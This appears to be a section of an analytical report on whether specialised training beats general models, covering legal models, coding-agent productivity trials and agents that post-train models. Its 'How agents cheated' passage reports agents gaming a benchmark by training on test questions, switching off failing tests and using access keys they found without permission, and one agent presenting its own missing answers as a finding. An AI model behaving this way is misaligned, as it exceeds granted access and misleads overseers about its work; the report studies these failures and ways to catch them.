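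The result on APEX Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, needs a larger correction, because training accounts for only 6.5 points of the 15.2-point gain. Fireworks presents the full rise, from 58.8% for Kimi K3 to 74.0% for Tenet, as evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar tasks. The Kimi K3 score came from Mercor's harness, but Tenet ran in Harvey's. Harvey discloses that Kimi K3 without the training scores 67.5% in Harvey's harness, so the change of harness accounts for the other 8.7 points. Tenet's six-point gain on Redline Bench is better evidence that the training transfers, because Tenet used that benchmark's own harness.

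Training made no significant difference on PRBench's hard questions, which test professional reasoning without a folder of files to work through. Thomson gained only 2.4 points on PRBench's hard legal questions. Harvey attributes its gains on LAB to more detailed answers and better citations. Both companies seem to have taught their models to work more thoroughly, but improved their reasoning on the hardest questions less. This pattern does not hold for every kind of reasoning, since Thomson's average over twelve legal reasoning tests rose by 6.7 points.

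### Tenet and the upgrade from Kimi K2.6 to K3

A company with an older Kimi model could also have gained by switching to Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis ran LAB independently and found that Kimi K2.6 completed none of the tasks, while Kimi K3 completed 26.7%, according to the developer's website (Kimi, 2026). Kimi K3's score was the highest in the evaluation, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 14.2%.

This 26.7-point jump cannot be compared directly with Tenet's nine points to show how much the better base model contributed relative to legal training, because the figures come from runs with different harnesses and different AI judges. Kimi K3 scored 26.7% in Artificial Analysis's run and 10.8% in the run that Harvey used, so the set-up alone changed the same model's score by 16 points. The all-pass rate also does little to distinguish weaker models, since Kimi K2.6 could have met half of the criteria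 or 90% of them and still scored zero.

A fair test would run Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3 and a version of each trained on Harvey's tasks in the same set-up, and report the criterion-pass rate as well. Even then, any gain from K2.6 to K3 might not come purely from general capability, because Kimi's developer may have included legal work in its own training. The independent run does show that Harvey started from a model that was already very good at LAB.

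### Training a model to use its harness

Harvey trained other models for some jobs. One project was on due diligence, in which lawyers search a company's records for risks before a client buys it. A single task can involve 80 million tokens of documents, far more than a model can read at once. No general model or standard coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria.

Harvey and the company Baseten then built a new harness around GLM-5.2. The main agent keeps the documents in a programming environment, searches them with code, and sends parts of the work to helper agents that have their own context. GLM-5.2 met 46.1% of the criteria in this harness, and 60.1% after the companies fine-tuned it on its own most thorough attempts.

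The 14-point gain is more convincing than Tenet's headline scores because the model and harness were the same before and after training. In the Stanford students' experiment on LAB, by contrast, their legal harness helped a small model greatly, but fine-tuning on records from that harness did not. Harvey started from a much stronger model and selected attempts that covered the documents well, which may explain the difference.

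Most of the improvement came from correcting GLM-5.2's habit of delegating too little of the reading. Delegation is a work-management skill that would be equally useful for reviewing medical records or engineering files. The developer of a general model could well teach it too, so this gain may disappear with the next base model.

Harvey also reports a gain from training a model inside the product where it will be used, Review Table, which fills in a spreadsheet from as many as 10,000 documents. A version of GLM-5.2 trained for Review Table beat the strongest other models by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 points on citations, at about a tenth of the cost per cell. It learned to leave inapplicable questions unanswered and to cite the exact passage that supported an answer, which are as much conventions of the product as legal skills.

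### Knowledge that only one organisation has

Harvey's test of firm knowledge comes closest to isolating local information. Harvey and a company called Engram created about 100 million tokens of fictional client matters and asked agents to find useful precedents in them. No model could have seen these files during pre-training. A model that wasn't trained on them could still search them, but it reread the same files for every request.

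The companies had a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, explore the files in advance. It condensed what it found into a million tokens of notes and trained on material it had generated from them, which stored some of the knowledge in its weights. Harvey reports that this raised the criterion-pass rate by more than 15% and the share of completed tasks by nearly 10%, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points. The model also used 58% fewer tokens on completed tasks. It was competitive with leading general models at about a tenth of their cost per request.

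Better access to information could therefore partly make up for a weaker model. The result doesn't show whether the notes or the changed weights helped more, but only the notes would carry over to the firm's next model. Real client files are messier than invented ones. A firm also has to keep some clients' information from lawyers who work for other clients, which is harder once the information is in the weights.

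Public training data do not include C3 AI's proprietary Type System. According to Lorica, retrieval alone did little to help models work with it, and even the strongest general models needed agents and tools to pass most of the company's coding tests. Models needed both the missing information and enough general capability to look it up, try it in code and correct their mistakes.

Training on expert ratings can give a model local information that retrieval cannot find because it is not in any document. Kardos-Nyheim gives the example of an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Indemnities are important in most commercial contracts but rarely matter in non-disclosure agreements, and a model trained on legal doctrine alone may give them equal prominence in both. Thomson Reuters hired lawyers straight from commercial practice to supply this judgement, and experienced practitioners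 spent months listing what a good answer must contain.

However, experts do not always agree on the standard. Kardos-Nyheim cites a study in which three legal experts scored the same answers on a ten-point scale and differed by almost two points on average. A model trained on all their scores may learn a compromise that none of them would endorse. Thomson Reuters therefore spent much of its effort on making its experts' ratings consistent.

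### Cursor's Composer

Cursor's coding model, Composer, allows a rough comparison between more RL on the same base model and a switch to a new one. Composer 1.5 used the same pre-trained model as Composer 1 but 20 times as much RL, and its score on Cursor's internal benchmark rose from 38.0 to 44.2. For Composer 2, which Cursor described in a March 2026 technical report, it switched to the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and added continued pre-training on code before RL. The score rose to 61.3.

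The larger step came with the new base model, but Cursor changed its training at the same time, so the 17 points do not isolate the effect of the base. The first step is easier to interpret because the base stayed the same, and it shows that a great deal of extra RL brought a moderate gain. Cursor is also well placed to use RL, because software can check much of the model's work and Cursor can train the model in the same harness its customers use.

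### How far to trust company reports

Each company designed some of the tests it used to judge its own models. Such tests can resemble customers' work more closely, and private questions cannot leak into other developers' training data. But Harvey trained Tenet on tasks with the same structure as its own benchmark, LAB, so part of the gain may come from learning what Harvey considers a good document. Results on other companies' benchmarks deserve more weight, provided the harness is the same.

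Small choices in testing can also create a lead. In July 2026 Thomson Reuters announced that Thomson had scored highest of the compared models on PRBench's hard legal questions, with 35.2% against 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. In the technical report a month later, Thomson scored 31.6%, practically equal to Opus. Thomson had been given extra computation on some tasks in the July test, which may explain the change. LawNext also noticed that the company had tested GPT-5.5 without its reasoning mode. The company answered that extra computation had raised Thomson's overall average only from 0.787 to 0.789, but a small effect on an average can still decide which model comes first on one benchmark.

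The partners have their own interests, since Fireworks sells training services and the company behind Kimi benefits if customers believe its models are good at law. Companies whose training failed have little reason to write about it, so the published projects are probably more successful than the typical one. Nobody knows how many firms spent a few million dollars on training and then went back to a general model.

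The most believable findings are those that do not help the company that published them. Thomson Reuters reported that its model had become worse at coding, that fusion gave its base model most of the same improvement, and that the base model's citations were already good. Harvey disclosed how much its harness contributed on APEX Agents and reported that its gain on PRBench was not significant. These findings all point to a smaller role for specialisation than the announcements suggest.

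### Cost and control

A company may have good reasons to train a model that is no better than the best general one. Kardos-Nyheim writes that Thomson Reuters worried about depending on another company's design and prices, and about needing a capability that no developer planned to build. Owning the weights also lets a company decide how its model discusses politics and prevents anyone else from withdrawing or changing the model.

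Whether training saves money depends on how much work the model does:

requests needed to break even = cost of training / saving per request

Suppose one answer to a research question costs $1 and fusion with the untrained model costs $4. If the trained model matches that quality with a single answer, it saves $3 per request. The $450,000 training run would then pay for itself after 150,000 requests, and the full $40 million after about 13 million. Thomson Reuters might get that many requests across its customers, but a single law firm probably would not. If a better base model arrives before the training has paid for itself, the company has to pay for another run or give up the saving.

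Because companies have these motives, their decision to train a model is weak evidence about what limits quality. Thomson Reuters could rationally spend $40 million even if a general model with access to Westlaw wrote equally good reports, because the company would still gain control over the model and perhaps reduce its running costs.

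## Coding agents: benchmark scores and real engineering work

Independent researchers have examined coding agents more closely than the legal models that companies train for themselves. They have timed developers at work and asked project maintainers to judge code that had passed automated tests. Most of the agents they studied used general models not adapted to the project, so the agents' failures suggest some of what adaptation would need to provide.

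### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they already knew well. They picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, broke up the large ones into pieces that would take an hour or two, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

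The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet they estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, a figure quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

The trial measured how long tasks took, but could not show why the developers were slower with AI. The models may have been too weak, or the developers may have known their projects so well that an agent new to the code could help them little. Willison suspects that people need a lot of practice before AI tools speed them up. The sample was also small, and in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The same participant found the models much more capable by the middle of 2025 than in February.

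### The follow-up, and a new design

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), while the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have changed either group's speed.

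METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to join for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, and another finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

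A study can underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks where AI helps. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves two of the ten hours, or 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps, researchers will measure a saving of half an hour in seven hours, or about 7%.

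METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speedup of 6% in the same data and estimates speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. Under assumptions that deliberately favour AI, its estimate is 20%.

Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature. If strict project standards had been the main obstacle in early 2025, these developers should have gained more than the original group. They apparently gained less, but the intervals overlap and the two groups may have withheld different tasks, so this is weak evidence against that explanation.

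METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, gives the newest estimate of a speedup and uses a different design. Every participant had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Participants could not hold back awkward tasks, and none had to work without AI.

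The pilot shows a large gain from switching from one general model to another, with no adaptation to the task. But the task suits such a gain, because anyone can score it with a timer and it probably depends very little on a project's conventions. The pilot also compares only two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI.

Self-reported gains are higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had tripled their speed. They estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed before. The survey's figures may well be too high, since developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speedup by about 39 percentage points.

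### Code that passes the tests but nobody would merge

Developers propose a change to a project as a pull request. The project's maintainers read it and either merge it into the code or ask for corrections. Most coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of this review.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the 2025 trial. Human maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then examined 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

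| Problem | In 11 attempts that failed the tests | In 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors of formatting or typing | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code, such as long-winded or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

The last column covers only four attempts, so 75% means three of them. Even so, passing the tests seems mostly unrelated to whether the agent wrote documentation or followed the project's format. Each fault is easy to fix alone, but every attempt had at least three.

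METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes to repair an average attempt, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The developers in the trial lost time, even though these estimates imply a saving of more than half an hour on a 78-minute task. Writing instructions, waiting and checking may have used up the saving, or METR's estimates, which it calls very rough, may have been too low.

METR (2026) published a larger test in March, this time with four actual maintainers of three well-known Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

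METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure to allow for inconsistent reviewing, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 34/68, or 50%. After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 points below their benchmark scores, down from 35, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The models had a single attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, which made the evaluation harder than real work in that respect. But METR also made it easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four of the passing attempts in 2025.

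The reasons for rejection changed as the models improved:

- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet:** many more patches passed, but maintainers also found more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem.
- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus:** the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only poor code quality against them.
- **Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet:** most of the improvement was in code quality.

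GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was much worse. Models with nearly equal benchmark scores can therefore produce code that needs quite different amounts of correction.

METR also found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, which would mean the gap was growing, but the evidence for this is poor. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that led the field at release, and it did not appear in scikit-learn.

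Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

### Paid work and larger projects

The models in the maintainers' test date from 2024 and 2025. Tests of newer models show rapid progress, especially when a task comes with a complete description. METR reported in April 2026 that agents could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks, such as rebuilding a 16,000-line program. The original program defines what the copy has to do, so the agent has few requirements to guess. Two general models also did well on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded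 in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, and the open-weight Kimi K3 was close behind, at 90%.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects that include web apps and data analysis but also architecture, animation and product design. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and count a project as automated if a client would accept the agent's version as at least equally good. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent automated six projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the latest scores, Anthropic's November figures of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

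No client trained any of these models, so most of the rise should count as general progress, though some of it came from the harness. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models over 30 professional programs, control of a graphical desktop, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because its tokens cost more.

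Scores on the index also depend on whether people or an AI judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with people about older models, but the judge then passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which current agents do badly. Harvey's legal benchmark also relies on AI judges, though this problem may be smaller for documents.

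On professional work, models still often earn high partial scores without meeting the required standard. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry. The leading entry, Gemini 4 Carbon, averaged 77.4% but passed only 45.9% of the tasks. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that a human employee would have to meet, but Epoch AI would have rejected or returned their work on every task. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard for employees.

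The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. But Hong and colleagues had to drop a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

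### Why Anthropic's code figures do not measure output

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to Infobae (October 2026), the daily amount of code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. These figures measure who wrote the code and how much, rather than how quickly tasks were finished, so they need not conflict with trials that find speedups of a few per cent.

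The 90% is the share of the code's text that Claude wrote. Code could count as Claude's even if an engineer decided what to build, threw away three versions and corrected the fourth. The share could be 90% whether the company finished ten times as much work as before or the same amount.

The 45-fold increase measures the volume of code. If a model writes 300 lines where an engineer would have written 100, the volume triples but the program does nothing more. Long-winded code, one of the faults METR's reviewers looked for, therefore raises the figure. The increase is also hard to reconcile with Claude's 90% share if both count the same code. With exactly 45 times as much code and 90% of it written by Claude, each engineer would personally be writing 4.5 times as much as in 2024, although the company says its engineers increasingly direct and review. For them to write only as much as before,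 Claude's share would have to be about 98%.

Even an engineer who really coded 45 times as fast would not get 45 times as much done, because coding is only part of the job. METR (2026) uses this formula for researchers who divide their time between coding and other work:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

U is the gain in total output, β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, g is the speedup in coding, and σ describes how easily extra code can take the place of other work. METR does not know the right value of σ for AI research and tries a range. If coding took half the time, the results are:

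| Extra code can replace other work | Coding 3 times as fast | Coding 45 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Well (σ = 2) | 2.0 | 23 |

Company data suggest that extra code is a poor substitute for other work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that had adopted AI tools with those that adopted them later or not at all. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished tasks rose only slightly, if at all, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton estimate that finished tasks were also no bigger than before.

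They trace the loss to code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Given METR's tests, one would expect this from code that works but does not meet the project's standards. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers. Individual developers produced more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output. The Faros data cannot show that AI caused the bugs, and both datasets largely predate the strongest models of 2026.

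Anthropic's progress in AI research has also sped up far less than its code output has grown. METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this estimate closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

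A better measure would estimate how much work the code represents. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes that OpenAI had merged into its coding agent, Codex. On a small but growing share of the days contributors worked, their merged changes would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. This measure doesn't reward long-winded code if the AI estimates are sound, but it can't show whether anyone needed the changes.

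People use AI for tasks that they would otherwise have skipped, which is a problem for all these measures. METR distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. If an engineer uses AI to build a tool in one hour that would have taken twenty hours by hand, the speedup on that task is 20-fold. But if the tool is worth only two hours of work, the net gain in value is one hour. This may be why the workers in METR's survey reported a larger increase in speed than in value.

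### Sorting the failures by cause

An agent can fail at real engineering work because its general ability is too weak, because it does not know the codebase's standards, or because nobody wrote down what the work required. The recorded failures divide roughly as follows.

| Likely cause | Recorded failures | Change with newer general models |
|---|---|---|
| Weak general ability | Code that fails the tests, breaks other code or does not solve the stated problem | Large fall |
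| Unfamiliarity with the codebase's standards | Missing documentation, wrong format, style that does not fit | Some fall in well-known public projects; no data on private ones |
| Unwritten requirements | Corrections that the task, the code and the project's documents would not lead anyone to expect | Nobody has measured it |

Failures of general ability declined most clearly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues in METR's maintainer study, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed on 63, although nobody had adapted either model to the projects. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index continue this trend into late 2026. General ability still limits some work. For example, GPT-6 Astra misread its own failed runs, and spotting that mistake required no knowledge of Epoch AI's house rules.

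Complaints about code quality also fell between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This is weak evidence that better general models learn any project's standards for themselves, because scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest are famous public projects, and a model has probably seen their code and many of their past reviews in training. It would not have seen a company's private codebase. Anthropic may also have trained the newer model to write cleaner code, and GPT-5's low marks for quality suggest that code quality depends on the AI developer's choices as well as on the model's general capability.

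An agent may also be able to find out a standard it does not know. METR reviewed the tasks in its 2025 comparison and concluded that none required private knowledge, because both projects are well documented and hold their discussions in public. The agent could have looked up the rules on documentation and formatting, so its failures there were not, strictly speaking, due to missing local information. It either did not look or did not act on what it found. A reminder might have been enough, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6 when a skill file told it about the filter it kept leaving out. METR thinks that better prompts could fix many of the code quality problems, but did not test this with the maintainers.

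Unwritten requirements are the hardest to identify. OpenAI notes that the people behind a pull request often settle its details in a long discussion, so the original issue may not describe everything the final code had to do. The maintainers in METR's study also rejected 32% of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. Some of that is ordinary inconsistency between reviewers, and standards may have risen. Either way, part of what a reviewer wants cannot be found in the task or the project's rules, and an agent judged on one attempt cannot ask about it.

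Some failures have more than one possible explanation. When Epoch AI asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style, the model produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. The examples showed the standard, though perhaps no document stated it. But a designer with years at Epoch AI also knows things that the examples don't show, so this test doesn't show whether the model was poor at learning from examples or the examples left something out.

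The productivity trials record only how long people took, so they cannot separate the causes. Chen and Stratton's data cannot separate them either, because a reviewer may send back a change that is wrong, that breaks a house rule, or that differs from what the reviewer had in mind, and each adds to the same review time.

A better test would use private codebases that no model has seen, and give the same tasks to an agent under four conditions:

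1. The agent gets the code and the task as a colleague wrote it.
2. It also gets the project's written rules and a sample of past reviews.
3. It can also put questions to a maintainer, who may explain what the project wants but may not point out bugs or suggest code.
4. A skilled developer who is new to the project does the task with everything the agent had in the third condition.

Maintainers would judge all the results without knowing who wrote them. Suppose they accepted 40% of the agent's work in the first condition, 60% in the second and 75% in the third, and 90% of the newcomer's work. The 20-point gain from the rules and reviews would measure how much the agent's unfamiliarity with the standards had held it back, and the 15-point gain from the answers would measure the effect of unwritten requirements. The remaining 15-point gap between the agent and the newcomer would be the best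 estimate of missing general ability. The 10% of the newcomer's work that was rejected would reflect the difficulty of the tasks and the reviewers' inconsistency.

Running the first three conditions with both an older and a newer general model would show which of these gaps closes without adaptation. If only the last gap closed, companies would still have to supply their standards and answer questions, no matter how good the next model was. Adding a version of the agent trained on the project's past changes could show whether training supplies this information better than documents do. With METR's 95 issues and two models, the first three conditions alone would produce 570 patches, almost twice as many as METR's four maintainers reviewed.

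## Research tasks: can agents do AI research and adapt models themselves

Adapting a model is skilled engineering work, and AI companies now give part of it to agents. If a general model can adapt other models well, each better general model also makes specialisation cheaper, and training a model and waiting for a better one become more similar choices. Research is also a useful test of what limits agents, because it requires technical skill, judgement about what to try, knowledge of a laboratory's own systems and a lot of computing power.

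### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can adapt a model without help. Each agent had ten hours on one H100 chip to raise a small base model's score on a benchmark. It could search the web, collect training data and run experiments. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, agents get no starter code, set strategy or human help, and the final score is an average across four base models and seven benchmarks.

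The best agent averaged 23.2% in the first version of the *PostTrainBench* paper, from March 2026, and 27.9% in a later version. The makers' own instruction-tuned models averaged 51.1%. Agents could still outperform those models on a single skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own tuned version scored 67%.

Newer agents come closer. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives separate results for several base models. The table shows the Qwen3-4B results on four of the seven benchmarks and the weighted average of all seven.

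| Who trained the model | Function calling | School maths | Coding | Open-ended requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 0.0 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Grok 4.5 in Cursor | 0.0 | 59.8 | 34.5 | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.0 | 64.0 | 46.3 | 8.0 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 0.0 | 76.4 | 58.9 | 28.5 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 47.0 | 51.5 | 29.0 | 37.2 | 30.8 |
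| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 93.5 | 75.0 | 56.1 | 13.6 | 36.5 |
| The model's maker | 84.0 | 82.2 | 70.1 | 49.2 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed most of the distance between the base model and the maker's version:

(36.48 − 4.52) / (44.81 − 4.52) ≈ 79%

The agent and the maker each have an advantage in this comparison. The agent trains a separate model for each benchmark, while the maker's single model has to do well on all of them. But the maker could use far more than the agent's ten hours on one chip.

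The agents had very different strengths. Taking the best of the five results on each benchmark gives an unweighted average of 50.4, against 53.6 for the maker's version. The best result beat the maker's version on function calling and health questions, tied it on hard science questions, and fell about 6 to 12 points short on the other four benchmarks. Choosing the best results afterwards favors lucky runs, so 50.4 is somewhat too high. But on most of these benchmarks, ten hours were enough for at least one agent to get close. Much of the shortfall in a typical agent's average therefore seems to come from poor choices of data and method, and less from the limit on computing.

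A better harness can help with those choices. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reviews several harnesses that raised scores on this benchmark. DataMaster keeps a tree of the datasets an agent has tried, along with findings it can reuse. AutoTrainess turns planning, data preparation, training and evaluation into set procedures. RSI-Dojo instead generates practice tasks that developers can use to train the agent's own weights for post-training work. An agent that adapts models can therefore itself be a specialised model, and a higher score on PostTrainBench need not come from general capability.

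### How agents cheated

Rank and colleagues found agents training on the test questions, downloading an already tuned model instead of training one, and generating training data without permission, using access keys they came across. An agent that submits an already tuned model would match that model's score without having adapted anything.

The benchmark resets runs in which the agent cheated to the base model's score. This makes low results harder to interpret. Kimi K3's zero on function calling, for example, could come from failed training or from a reset. *To Train or To Game*, a discussion of the paper, argues that the benchmark's design leads to cheating because the agent has to raise one number, cheating is often the easiest way to do it, and the penalty comes only afterwards. The criticism is fair, but a company that asks an agent to improve its model's score on an internal test creates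 the same situation. It would need test questions that the agent cannot access and someone to read the training records.

Cheating can also spread from agents to the models trained on their work. *No Second Run* describes a team that produced training data by having agents solve old software problems. Some agents fetched the original fix from the project's history, installed a version of the program that already contained it, or switched off the failing tests. A model trained on records of this work would learn to do the same, so the team had other agents search the records for these tricks and flag suspicious cases.

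### Other tests of research work

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, is the best-known test of how results change with the time allowed for a task. Wijk and colleagues gave human experts and AI agents the same seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents of 2024 improved quickly at first and then gained little from more time.

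The point at which people overtake agents has probably moved a long way since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on a task, near the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. It also describes a test in which an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude achieved a 52-fold speedup on a test of making code run faster, compared with fourfold for skilled people.

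All of these tasks have a defined goal and a score. Anthropic divides building a frontier model into engineering (code, infrastructure and overseeing the training run) and research, which includes deciding what to work on. The tests mostly measure engineering. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing benchmarks are not enough to measure or forecast how far AI research is automated.

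One experiment at Anthropic did test judgement, by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the result as 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, but describes it both as picking a better step than the human and as matching the human's judgement. If 64% is the share of cases where Claude's choice was better, Claude usually chose better than the researchers at these moments. If it is the share where the two agreed, Claude still disagreed with them about a third of the time, and the figure doesn't show who was right. Many of the moments may also have been difficult because the researcher had just made a poor decision, which would make the human easier to beat.

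Epoch AI's first tests of agents on its own work show a weakness that such a comparison could miss. The agent that mistook its own missing answers for a finding about other models failed to question its data, which is a different error from choosing a bad next step.

### Anthropic's 26% estimate

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated how much of its own research and development AI was leading. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as one of three figures that would let the public follow progress inside AI companies. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

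1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, of which 378 are the most specific kinds of task.
3. Claude investigated how people at the company did each kind of task and how much of it AI did.
4. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully autonomous).

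At level 4, "lead", the AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude reached that level in about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It reached at least level 3, "collaboration", in over 90% of the work and did not reach level 5 in any of it.

Because the raters were Anthropic's own models, they may share Claude's blind spots about the quality of its work, and using a separate copy as judge does not remove them. A small rate of error could matter a lot:

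measured share = h × t + f × (1 − t)

Here t is the true share of work that Claude leads, h is the share of that work the judge correctly counts as led, and f is the share of other work the judge wrongly counts as led. If t is 15%, h is 90% and f is 15%, the measured share is 26%. But if f had also been 15% in February, that month's measured share would have been at least 15%, and it was under 1%. A constant error therefore cannot explain the rise, though the error could have grown. Most of the work in August was at level 3, and if the judge sometimes mistakes close collaboration for leadership, it would do so more often as collaboration becomes more common.

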